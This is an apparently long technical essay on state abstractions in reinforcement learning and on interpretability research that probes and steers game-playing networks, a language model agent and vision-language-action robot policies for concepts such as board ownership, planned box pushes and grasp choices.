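Suppose a robot has to lift a vessel by its handle, and can try a left grasp or a right grasp. It gets one attempt, so the value of each grasp is simply its reward:

| Vessel | Left grasp | Right grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Mug with its handle on the left | 1 | 0 |
| Mug with its handle on the right | 0 | 1 |
| Jug with its handle on the left | 2 | 0 |

Sorting by category puts the two mugs in the same group, so the robot has to treat them alike. If it meets them equally often, whichever grasp it uses will fail on half of them. If all three vessels are equally common, the robot's average reward is 1 per attempt, compared with 4/3 if it could see where the handle was.

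Sorting by best action merges the left-handled mug with the jug. This does no harm in a single attempt, because the left grasp is correct for both, but the robot can no longer tell that the jug is worth twice as much. That matters once the robot can choose which vessel to lift. Suppose it stands next to the left-handled mug, and walking to the jug reduces its reward by 0.5. Lifting the jug would yield $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$, and lifting the mug only 1. A planner that has merged the two vessels gives both the same value $v$, so it compares $v - 0.5$ with $v$ and stays with the mug.

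Walsh and colleagues report that, for the four finer abstractions, the best policy an agent can compute from the groups is also optimal in the original problem, but this may not hold for the abstraction that preserves only the best action. In their example, an agent moves around a grid that also has a colour and a counter. Preserving every action value requires both coordinates and the colour, because the colour changes the penalty for a useless action. Preserving the best action and its value requires only the two coordinates. Preserving only the best action requires just the horizontal coordinate, but planning with that alone gives a suboptimal policy.

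Grouping by action value separates the three vessels, because their pairs of values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 0). Bisimulation gives the same groups here, but it can be stricter. For example, one left-handled mug might give a reward of 1 when the robot lifts it, and another might give a reward of 1 only when the robot later puts it down. Without discounting, the two mugs have the same action values, but bisimulation separates them because the rewards arrive at different times.

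The affordance label "can be lifted with a left grasp" sorts these vessels in the same way as the best action, so it also misses the difference in reward. Adding the category fixes this, because "handle on the left" and "jug" together identify all three. But the category is useful only because jugs give a higher reward. If every correct grasp earned a reward of 1, the left-handled mug and the jug would have the same action values, and the robot wouldn't need to distinguish them.

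### Relabelling actions and simplifying models

The two mugs are mirror images, but the abstractions above can't use this because they compare the same action in both states. An MDP homomorphism can also relabel the actions. It maps each state $s$ to an abstract state $f_S(s)$ and each action to an abstract action $f_A(s,a)$, and it must preserve rewards and the probability of reaching each abstract state. If we relabel the grasps "towards the handle" and "away from the handle", their rewards are 1 and 0 for both mugs, so the mugs can share an abstract state. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) applies the idea to problems with symmetries. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) explains that the construction reduces to bisimulation if the action labels stay fixed. *Geometric Active Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) cites a theorem by Ravindran and Barto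 that an agent can convert an optimal policy for the abstract problem into an optimal one for the original. For this conversion, the robot must turn "towards the handle" back into left or right, so it still needs to know which side the handle is on. A probe placed before this step might find only "mug" and wrongly suggest that the policy had lost the handle's side.

An agent that plans with a learned model of the world can simplify the model too. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calls two models value equivalent if they give the same result for

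$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big]$$

for every policy $\pi$ and value function $v$ in some chosen sets. Such a model can disregard aspects of the environment that don't bear on the task, as *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learns roughly this kind of model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that its training sets targets for rewards, values and moves, but not for the model's predicted states. Jinke He (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, found that the model struggles to evaluate policies it hasn't encountered. A robot with a model like this could know that a left grasp lifts the jug and be badly wrong about a grasp it never tries. A probe for what the robot could do might then fail even though the robot acts well.

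### Choosing concepts by their effect on decisions

Exact abstractions are of little use with camera images, because hardly any two scenes have exactly the same action values. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) therefore studied approximate abstractions in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*. If each action's value differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between states in the same group, an agent that uses the groups loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ in total reward. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) turned this into a way to choose a concept vocabulary in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*. They count a concept as relevant if removing it would make the agent confuse states that call for different actions.

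Their method starts from a bank of yes-or-no concepts and picks at most $k$ of them. It measures how much a confusion between two states could matter by

$$D_{s,s'} = \max_a |Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)|,$$

and looks for the concepts that leave the smallest total $D$ among pairs they fail to separate. Suppose the bank for the three vessels contains only "is a mug" and "has its handle on the left", and the robot may have one of them. "Is a mug" confuses the two mugs, for which $D = 1$. "Has its handle on the left" confuses the left-handled mug with the jug, for which $D$ is also 1. The two concepts tie, although only the first makes the robot choose wrong grasps.

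A second requirement breaks the tie. The chosen concepts must separate some minimum share of the pairs with different best actions, which Raman and colleagues set at 75 percent in their experiments. There are two such pairs here, because the right-handled mug needs a different grasp from the other two vessels. "Is a mug" separates one pair and "has its handle on the left" separates both, so the method picks the handle concept. The bound on lost reward would have helped little with this choice, because with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ it allows a loss of 200, and no vessel gives a reward of more than 2.

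They tested the method in four games and control tasks and a simulator of insulin dosing, training policies that could act only on the chosen concepts, a quarter of each bank. When the concepts' values were always correct, the method beat random choice and two simpler selection rules in four of the five environments, by 159 percent in a pole-balancing task but by only 5 percent in a boxing game. It did poorly in the video game Pong, but did well there when a network had to predict the concepts from images. The method also helped when someone corrected half of the concepts during a run. Reward was then 87 percent higher than with any alternative in a task with a key and a locked door, and 0.5 percent higher in the boxing game.

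They also applied it to photographs of birds, for which earlier researchers had picked 112 of 312 attributes by hand. The method picked the same 112, but so did a rule that ranked attributes by how much they varied, so this result is weak evidence for selecting attributes by their relevance to decisions.

The method could help decide which labels are worth collecting for a robot policy. A bank might include the names of the groceries, their positions, their widths relative to the gripper and whether anything blocks the arm. Raman and colleagues mostly used thresholds on quantities such as position and speed, so their experiments don't show whether categories or affordances would work better. The method also needs estimates of action values, which training on demonstrations doesn't supply. These estimates needn't be perfect, since an error of at most $\delta$ raises the largest difference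 within a group by at most $4\delta$. Even with good estimates, the method would identify what a successful policy needs to distinguish, which might differ from what a particular VLA distinguishes.

### What capable agents must model

Theorems about world models make a stronger claim, that good enough behaviour guarantees certain information inside the agent, however its designers built it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent is competent if, for every goal in a large set, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. They prove that anyone who can query such an agent can estimate the environment's transition probabilities from its choices alone, with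 an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where $P$ is the true probability of the transition. For a transition with $P = 0.9$, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$ gives an error of at most 0.045.

The proof makes the agent bet. Suppose a gripper lifts a carton in 90 percent of attempts. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve by committing either to at most $k$ successful lifts in ten attempts or to more than $k$. An optimal agent commits to "more than 8" when $k = 8$, because nine or ten successes have a combined probability of 74 percent. When $k = 9$, it switches to "at most 9", which has a probability of 65 percent. From the switch alone, we can infer that the success rate lies between about 84 and 93 percent, and more attempts would narrow the range.

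The theorem depends on goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next state without its choices revealing anything definite about the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. They tested the multi-step result in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents completely failed at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents learned to pursue longer goals.

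*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act at random or can't see the whole state. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) earlier proved that an agent must learn a causal model to do well under a large set of changes to its environment. Its proof covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, such as classifying pictures, so it doesn't apply directly to a robot arm.

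A robot sometimes has to remember what it can no longer see, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a bound for this case. Suppose a robot saw a mug's handle a moment ago, but the body of the mug now hides it. A left grasp would succeed with probability 0.95 after one history of observations and 0.05 after another. If the robot's memory merges the two histories, it has to make the same prediction after both. When the histories are equally common, that prediction is right only half the time, compared with 95 percent for a robot that remembers which one occurred. A robot with low regret, meaning performance close to the best possible, therefore can't merge situations that call for different confident predictions.

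A policy for a single objective needs much less information about its environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, find that an optimal policy for one reward function provides exactly $n\log_2 m$ bits of information about an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions, if every set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand. With three states and two actions, that is three bits, just enough to specify the best action in each state. An agent may also need only a partial model that covers the actions in an affordance set, an approach that *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) explores.

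These theorems give little reason to expect a world model in the VLAs that Jiang and colleagues tested. Those VLAs usually ignored a change in the requested object, so they don't meet the condition of competence across many goals. They could still have a good world model and use it badly, and Richens and colleagues acknowledge that a probe might find a model that their method misses for this reason. They also stress that their theorem shows the information exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it.

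### From what a task needs to what a policy represents

A policy can distinguish more than it needs. All the abstractions on the ladder limit which states an agent may merge, but none requires it to merge any. For equal action values, the condition is

$$\phi(s_1)=\phi(s_2)\ \Rightarrow\ Q^*(s_1,a)=Q^*(s_2,a)\ \text{for all } a,$$

and a network that preserves every detail of the image satisfies it automatically. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, make the same point about richer representations. One that can predict rewards and the next observation also contains what the agent needs to predict action values, while the reverse needn't be true. Good behaviour therefore sets a minimum for what a policy distinguishes but no maximum. Object names left over from pretraining can therefore stay readable in a VLA even if no movement depends on them.

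Training a network to discard such details is harder than the theory suggests. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods based on an approximate version of bisimulation, which train a network to represent two observations similarly if they lead to similar rewards and futures. It tested them on 370 combinations of simulated control tasks and distractions, such as random noise and moving backgrounds. When the effect of this training objective was isolated, it improved the filtering of distractions only marginally, and simpler methods without it performed surprisingly well. If networks keep irrelevant details even when trained not to, being able to read a detail from an ordinary VLA is weak evidence that its policy needs it.

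A policy can also distinguish less than the task requires. Imitation training only requires it to represent what changes the demonstrator's movements in the recorded data. If every mug in the demonstrations has its handle on the left, a policy that always grasps on the left copies them perfectly without representing the handle's side. Nayebi notes that the theorems, similarly, don't show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Most LIBERO-Object tasks fix the target's position, so they don't test whether the policy can find the target.

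A policy trained by imitation can lose information about how much each object is worth even more easily. If demonstrators use the same movement for the left-handled mug and the jug, nothing in the training objective distinguishes a vessel worth 1 from a vessel worth 2. The robot can still lift both correctly, because copying the best action doesn't require comparing values. It would struggle only if it had to choose between them in a situation that no demonstrator had faced. So it wouldn't be surprising if a probe failed to find value in such a policy, and the failure wouldn't mean that the policy lacked the distinctions it needs for grasping.

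A linear probe may miss a necessary distinction even when a policy represents it. Nayebi proves that if two agents have vanishingly small regret on the same tests and make no unnecessary distinctions, their memories are the same up to an invertible recoding. We can then work out one agent's memory state from the other's, but a distinction that a linear probe can read as a weighted sum in one memory may not be readable that way in the other.

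Suppose a robot sometimes sees the table through a camera behind the robot and sometimes through a camera facing it. One unit in its network has $x_1 = 1$ for the camera behind and $-1$ for the camera in front, and another has $x_2 = 1$ if the handle appears on the left of the image and $-1$ if it appears on the right. The left grasp is correct exactly when $x_1x_2 = 1$, so the two numbers together determine the correct grasp. But if all four combinations are equally common, a linear probe fitted by least squares to predict the grasp from them has weights of zero and gives the same answer every time.

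A probe that can multiply its inputs would get every case right even if the policy never combined the two numbers and always grasped on the left, because the probe would combine them itself. Giving the probe a proposed grasp and having it predict the result would leave the same ambiguity. A linear probe that fails at this layer but succeeds at a later one would be better evidence that the policy itself computes which side to grasp.

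## Concepts defined relative to the agent in game-playing networks

A linear probe failed in much the same way on Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on the board game Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the model on 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it only the name of each square played, such as E3, and never the board, the colours or the rules. Its top prediction was still an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time.

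### Othello: black and white, or mine and yours

To test whether the model represented the state of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4 percent of squares wrong at every layer of the model, while probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7 percent wrong. They concluded that the model's representation of the board was "nonlinear in an essential way".

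The linear result is worse than it looks, because the probes recovered hardly any information about colour. About 47 percent of the squares were occupied, so a probe that identified every empty square and picked the colour of the rest at random would get about 23.5 percent of all squares wrong.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same model but changed the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was, and "yours" if it belonged to the other player.

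| Probe and labels | Lowest accuracy at any layer (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2 | 75.0 |
| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 63.4 | 98.7 |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 99.6 |

The two sets of labels carry the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is. Let $c$ be 1 for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one, and let $t$ be 1 when black is to move and $-1$ when white is. Then the label $m$, which is 1 for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours", is

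$$m = t\,c, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad c = t\,m.$$

If the model represents $m$ along one direction and $t$ along another, a linear probe can't multiply them to recover the colour, just as it couldn't combine the camera's position with the handle's side to find the correct grasp. If the researchers had used only positions with black to move, "mine" and "black" would have meant the same thing, and a linear probe would have succeeded with either label. The nonlinear probe could multiply $m$ and $t$, so its high accuracy hid the mismatch between the researchers' labels and the concepts the model represented.

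*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's. A model that represents discs as "mine" or the opponent's can therefore apply the same rule on every turn.

Nanda and colleagues also checked that the model uses these directions. They changed a disc's owner by adding the probe's vector to the residual stream, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the added vector. They found attention heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's. A linear probe could also read which discs had just changed colour, an event rather than a state of the board.

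These labels don't explain everything the model does. Late in a game, it often gets the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it gets the board right, which suggests that it also uses some simpler method. "Mine" also doesn't refer to a lasting agent. Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves, so "mine" changes sides every turn, and the model never tries to win. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven language models trained on Othello all learned the layout of the board, so at least that result isn't limited to one network.

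### Sokoban: where a box will go next

In the puzzle Sokoban, a figure has to push boxes onto targets. The figure can't pull, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban well without being given a model of the game to plan with. The network's internal state has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. The network updates this state in three steps, called ticks, before every move.

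The researchers guessed that the network plans with two concepts, each of which labels every square up, down, left, right or never. The first is the direction in which the figure will next step onto the square, and the second is the direction in which the figure will next push a box off it. Both depend on what the figure does later, so the researchers took the labels from completed games.

A linear probe given only the 32 numbers for one square predicted the four directions with $F_1$ scores of 0.72 to 0.84 for the figure's steps and 0.80 to 0.93 for the pushes. The same kind of probe never scored above 0.31 when given the square's visible contents instead. Adding the activity of the neighbouring squares improved the scores only slightly, so the network seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

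Bush and colleagues then tried other labels. The direction in which the figure leaves a square was somewhat harder to read than the direction in which it arrives. For boxes, the direction of leaving was slightly easier to read. This fits the rules, because the figure pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that square. They also tried to predict the figure's action one to ten moves ahead. The probe for this received a whole layer's activity and had 64 times as many parameters, yet it did only slightly better than a probe on the visible board. A researcher who had used only these action labels might have concluded that the network doesn't plan.

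The probes also show the plan forming. Several routes grow at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes change when they are found to be blocked. When the researchers made the figure stand still for the first five moves of a level, the decoded plan matched its later behaviour increasingly well over the 15 extra ticks.

In one set of levels, the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the figure needs to enter later. The network solved at least half of these levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but had to stand still for three moves to do so when it was fourteen. We would expect this if the plan has to extend backward along the corridor before it can change the first push.

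To test whether the plan controls behaviour, they built 200 levels in which the figure could take a short or a long route. To steer the network, they added the probe's vector for "never" at the squares along the short route and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The figure solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the layer. In 200 similar levels with two routes for a box, the figure pushed it the long way in 56 to 81 percent. Random vectors of similar size had the same effect in 28 to 34 percent of the first set and 4 to 32 percent of the second.

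These levels were simple and specially built. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) tested a network of the same design on difficult standard levels and compared four kinds of label. The last column shows how often the character acted as the new label required after an edit.

| Label | $F_1$ (%) | Edits that worked (%) |
|---|---|---|
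| Direction in which a box will move from a square | 86.4 | 49.3 |
| Direction in which the figure will move at a square | 72.3 | 7.1 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 |

Of these concepts, "next box" comes closest to naming the object the agent is after. It was about as easy to read as the figure's direction, but editing it had little effect. Box directions were much easier to read, and editing them had much more effect. The probe predicted at least 90 percent of box movements fifty moves in advance. The success rate for editing box directions rose to 82.5 percent when the researchers counted an edit as successful if it could send the box in any of the other three directions without an obvious dead end.

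The low score for the figure's own direction was partly due to the probe. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), the researchers read individual channels instead of using probes. Each channel holds one number per square. In some channels, for example, a high value at a square means that a box there will go right. By editing the channels for the figure's movement, they changed its action in 53.2 percent of cases, compared with 20.7 percent for the earlier probe under the more generous way of counting. The probes had also given weight to channels that only correlated with the plan.

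Taufeeque and colleagues could then trace how the network builds a route. Starting from the boxes and targets, its weights copy activity from one square to the next in the channel's direction. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. If two directions are active at the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker, much as in Cisek's model of competing actions. Their earlier study had found no sign that the network compares the values of whole plans. The two findings are compatible because this competition takes place one square at a time.

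Training penalised every move, which favoured short routes, and the network usually picks them. But the channels don't store a route's length. The network tends to pick a shorter route because it links the box to the target sooner. A probe for route length in these channels could therefore find nothing, even though the figure's behaviour shows a clear preference for short routes.

### A maze with cheese

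The researchers who moved the coin in CoinRun also trained a network to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) put the cheese elsewhere in about 5,000 mazes where the network had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. Mini and colleagues found that it was more likely to do so when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after they accounted for the length of the path.

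About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels out of 128 with high values where the cheese was. Replacing the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was in a different place changed the figure's most likely move at the fork in 40 percent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move changed in only 11 percent, so the channels mostly affect behaviour through the cheese's location.

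They could also redirect the figure by setting one number in one channel to a high value at a chosen spot, out of 32,768 numbers at that layer. They scored this by the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$ of the $n$ moves along the direct route to the spot:

$$\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Big)^{1/n}.$$

In small mazes with the cheese removed, editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all eleven gave 0.695. These scores reflect the probability of each step along the route, not the chance of arriving. With a probability of 0.647 at every step, the agent would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only 1.3 percent of the time, though it might still arrive after a detour. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

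Mini and colleagues describe these channels as representing a goal, but a high value could mean either that the cheese is at that location or that the agent should go there. The first seems more likely, because the agent sometimes ignored the edited spot, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese, and it was harder to redirect to places far from its usual route to the corner. The channels seem to mark a possible target that the rest of the network may or may not steer the agent towards.

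The object category "cheese" is useful here, but the mazes contained no other object worth reaching, so "the thing to reach" would describe the channels equally well.

### A language model's map and plans

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for similar representations in GPT-OSS-20B, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. The model received a grid as text, with one token for each cell, and had to reach a goal cell one move at a time. It could reason in writing before each move.

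They trained a probe to predict what each cell contained from the model's activity and the cell's coordinates. A probe with a hidden layer got about 70 percent of cells right and a linear probe 39.1 percent, from which they inferred that the model represents the map nonlinearly. After Othello-GPT, we might suspect the labels, but the linear probe has a more basic problem. For activity $h$ and a cell at $(x,y)$, its score for a label $k$ has the form

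$$s_k = w_k^\top h + u_k x + v_k y + b_k.$$

The term $w_k^\top h$ is the same for every cell in a grid. The activity can therefore change the odds of "goal" against "open" only by the same factor at every cell, so those odds rank the cells in the same order on every grid. This probe would fail no matter how the model represented the map. The Othello probes don't have this problem because they have separate weights for every square.

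The better probe produced blurred maps that often marked several cells as the goal, but the most likely cell was on average less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids. Walls were much harder to recover.

Arghal and colleagues then checked the model's moves against its own decoded map and found that, on average, 82.5 percent were optimal. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 percent were right on the decoded map. The researchers take this as evidence that many failures come from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but more of the moves overall, about 87 percent, were optimal on the real grid. Some of the wrong moves would also be right on a map with random errors of the same size.

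The researchers also decoded the next ten moves at once. Their probe got the next move right 41.5 percent of the time from activity before the written reasoning and 66.5 percent from activity after it. Activity before the reasoning was better for predicting all of the first five moves correctly, which the probe did 7.3 percent of the time. Random guessing would manage 0.1 percent, but this is a weak baseline because routes often continue in a straight line. The evidence that the model uses these representations is also weaker than in Sokoban. In preliminary tests, replacing activity changed the model's choices only when done at every layer at once.

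In one behavioural test, Arghal and colleagues put a key in a grid that had no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys matter. If so, an object category learned in pretraining can affect what an agent does even when the object is useless, and the vision-language part of a VLA might bring similar associations.

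### From game boards to robot arms

The labels that worked best in Othello and Sokoban describe a particular square, depend on who is acting and matter for a coming move. "Mine" at E3 helps determine where the player can go next, and "a box will go right from here" is part of the plan. The other two cases support this pattern less well, because the cheese channels mark a place in the maze regardless of where the figure is, and Arghal and colleagues didn't try labels such as "the goal is above the agent". Only the Othello and Sokoban studies directly compared rival vocabularies.

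A box on open floor can move in any of four directions. Bush and colleagues' label records the direction it will move, so the label is closer to an intention than an affordance. None of the other successful labels is quite an affordance either. Because the figure's abilities never changed, these experiments can't show whether the network also represents pushes the figure could make but won't.

The Sokoban labels were easier to choose because the network's designers gave its internal state the shape of the board, and because the game's rules concern neighbouring squares, which suggested looking for concepts tied to squares. In Othello, the first researchers tried "black" and "white", although "mine" looks obvious in hindsight because the two colours are interchangeable. Nanda and colleagues describe this danger as "projecting our preconceptions". Nobody can write down the rules of a kitchen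 as completely as those of a board game, and a robot's camera images don't divide the table into squares that stay the same when the camera moves.

Exact labels were also easy to produce. A short program can work out an Othello board from the list of moves, and Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million games to train their probes on. For a robot arm, a researcher could take a label such as "the gripper will next close here" from completed runs, much as Bush and colleagues did, but would have far fewer runs and less precise positions. The runs would also have to differ, because if the policy always followed the same path, every run would have the same labels and a probe could predict them perfectly without using the network's activity.

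## Concepts found inside vision-language-action models

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to probe OpenVLA in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, but few runs and little variety limited the study. They wanted a separate reasoning program to monitor the model as it worked, so they had to translate the model's activity into facts the program could use, such as "the bowl is on the plate".

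### Relations and subgoals

Lu and colleagues used LIBERO-Spatial, a set of ten tasks in which the arm must put one of two black bowls on a plate. The instruction identifies the bowl by its position, for example "between the plate and the ramekin". They wrote functions that checked the simulator for 224 facts about objects, such as whether one object was left of another or whether a drawer was open. Another 12 facts concerned action, such as "grasped" for a bowl and "should move towards" for the plate. They trained one linear probe for the object facts and one for the action facts at each of 33 stages of OpenVLA's language model.

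Accuracy was above 0.90 at most stages for both kinds of fact. The researchers had expected object facts to appear in earlier layers than action facts, but found no such pattern. They attribute this to the lack of variety in the tasks. Everything except the two bowls stood in the same place in every task, and the arm always carried a bowl to the plate.

The scoring also makes 0.90 hard to interpret. Lu and colleagues removed facts that were true less than 1 percent or more than 99 percent of the time, but did not balance the rest. If a fact is true 5 percent of the time, a probe that always outputs "no" is 95 percent accurate.

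"Should move towards" comes closest to naming a goal, but it records what the task requires. Lu and colleagues kept only successful runs, five per task, in which the arm does approach the correct object. The probe could therefore be tracking either the object the task requires or the one the policy has chosen. Runs in which the arm goes for the wrong object, like those Jiang and colleagues produced by changing the requested target, could distinguish the two. Lu and colleagues also didn't change any of OpenVLA's internal activity, so their results don't show that the model uses these facts.

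### Speed and height

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether changing a concept inside a VLA changes how the robot moves. They found their concepts through words. Every layer of a transformer has a feed-forward part, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i.$$

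Each "value vector" $w_i$ is the same for every input and is multiplied by a weight $f_i(x)$ that depends on the input. Because $w_i$ is in the same space as the network's final output, researchers can work out which tokens it favours. One vector in PaliGemma, for example, favours "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys". Häon and colleagues found such patterns about as often after robot training as before, even though the trained model outputs only movements.

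They then grouped vectors whose favoured tokens suggested "fast", "slow" or "up", and held one group's weights at a fixed value while OpenVLA carried out ten long LIBERO tasks. The hand moved 27.73 percent farther on average with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" groups. This compares the two kinds of group only with each other, so it doesn't show whether "fast" sped the arm up or "slow" slowed it down.

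Their tests with a physical arm suggest the second. They fine-tuned π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs movements as tokens, on demonstrations in which people moved a toy penguin along high or low paths and a toy seal quickly or slowly. The instructions didn't mention these differences. Steering with "low" lowered the arm's path and steering with "slow" shortened its predicted movements, but steering with "high" or "fast" made little difference. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already represent its usual path as high and fast.

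Buurmeijer and colleagues later tried value vectors on π0.5 in LIBERO and found a similar imbalance. Steering with the vectors kept the arm within the limit in about 74 percent of runs when it had to lift an object no more than 10 centimetres, but never succeeded when it had to lift the object at least 20 centimetres. The words a vector favours can therefore be a poor guide to the movement it produces.

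### Observable and controllable features

Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted their own steering directions to measured behaviour, and they defined what it means to read a feature or to control it. Let $\tau$ be a run and $\xi(\tau)$ the value of some feature of it, such as 1 if the arm grasped the mug by its handle and 0 otherwise. Let $x_\ell$ be the activity at layer $\ell$, averaged over tokens. The feature is observable at that layer if a single function $f_\ell$ gives

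$$f_\ell(x_\ell) = \xi(\tau)$$

for every input in some collection. It is controllable to a set of values $C$ if a single change to the layer's activity, applied to every input, always produces a run $\tilde\tau$ with $\xi(\tilde\tau) \in C$. No real feature meets either definition perfectly, so the researchers report how accurately a probe predicts the feature and how often steering produces the value they want.

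Both properties depend on the collection of inputs. For example, "going for the milk" could be observable in ten scenes where the milk stays in place, but no longer observable once the milk moves. A feature may also be unobservable early in a run, before the policy has settled on a grasp.

To steer, they first compute a linear probe's prediction $\hat\xi$. If it is below the lowest acceptable value $\xi_{\min}$, they add

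$$u = (\xi_{\min} - \hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert^2}$$

to every token, where $W$ holds the probe's weights. This is the smallest change that raises the probe's prediction to exactly $\xi_{\min}$. If the prediction is already acceptable, they add nothing. The method guarantees what the probe will predict, but not what the arm will do, so they also had to run the robot. The table gives the percentage of runs in which π0.5 made the choice they wanted. The wine bottle was simulated, and the other tests used a physical arm.

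| Preferred choice | No steering | Changed instruction | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle by its base, not its top | 28 | 40 | 73 |
| Coffee mug by its handle, not its rim | 14 | 46 | 74 |
| Banana, not metal fork | 52 | 40 | 100 |
| Glass bowl, not plastic bowl | 48 | 62 | 100 |

Steering worked better than words in all four tests. The labels record what the arm went on to do, so they come closer to intentions than "should move towards" does. For the mug, the researchers fitted the probe to the 50 unsteered runs. Only seven of those ended in a handle grasp, but that was evidently enough to find a direction that affects the choice of grasp.

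Buurmeijer and colleagues' results for movement commands are less convincing evidence of planning. Probes predicted upcoming movements about a third less well on DROID, a large set of demonstrations with real robots, than on LIBERO, although they predicted the hand's position equally well on both. The researchers suggest that LIBERO policies may have learned a fairly rigid mapping from the robot's state to its action. If so, a probe can predict the next movement from the hand's position alone, whether or not the network has planned it.

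### Features found without labels

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained SAEs without choosing concepts in advance. They used OpenVLA and two versions of π0.5, one fine-tuned on LIBERO and the other on DROID. At each time step they averaged a layer's activity over all its tokens, and the SAE represented this average using a dictionary of features, about 2,000 for most layers. They then examined 120 randomly chosen features and judged 95 interpretable, meaning that each was active during some recognisable event or visual state.

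Most features responded only to a particular episode or scene, and Swann and colleagues call these memorised. A general feature responds to the same kind of event in many different episodes. To sort thousands of features, the researchers labelled 30 by hand and fitted a classifier:

$$P(\text{general}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_1 o + \beta_2 c + \beta_3 a + \beta_4 r).$$

Here $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability, and $c$ is the share of all episodes in which the feature is ever active. Averaged over those episodes, $o$ is the number of times the feature switches on, $a$ is its peak activity, and $r$ is the fraction of the episode that each activation lasts. In layer 5 of π0.5's vision-language part, the classifier labeled 32 of 2,044 features as general in the LIBERO version and 104 of 2,046 in the DROID version.

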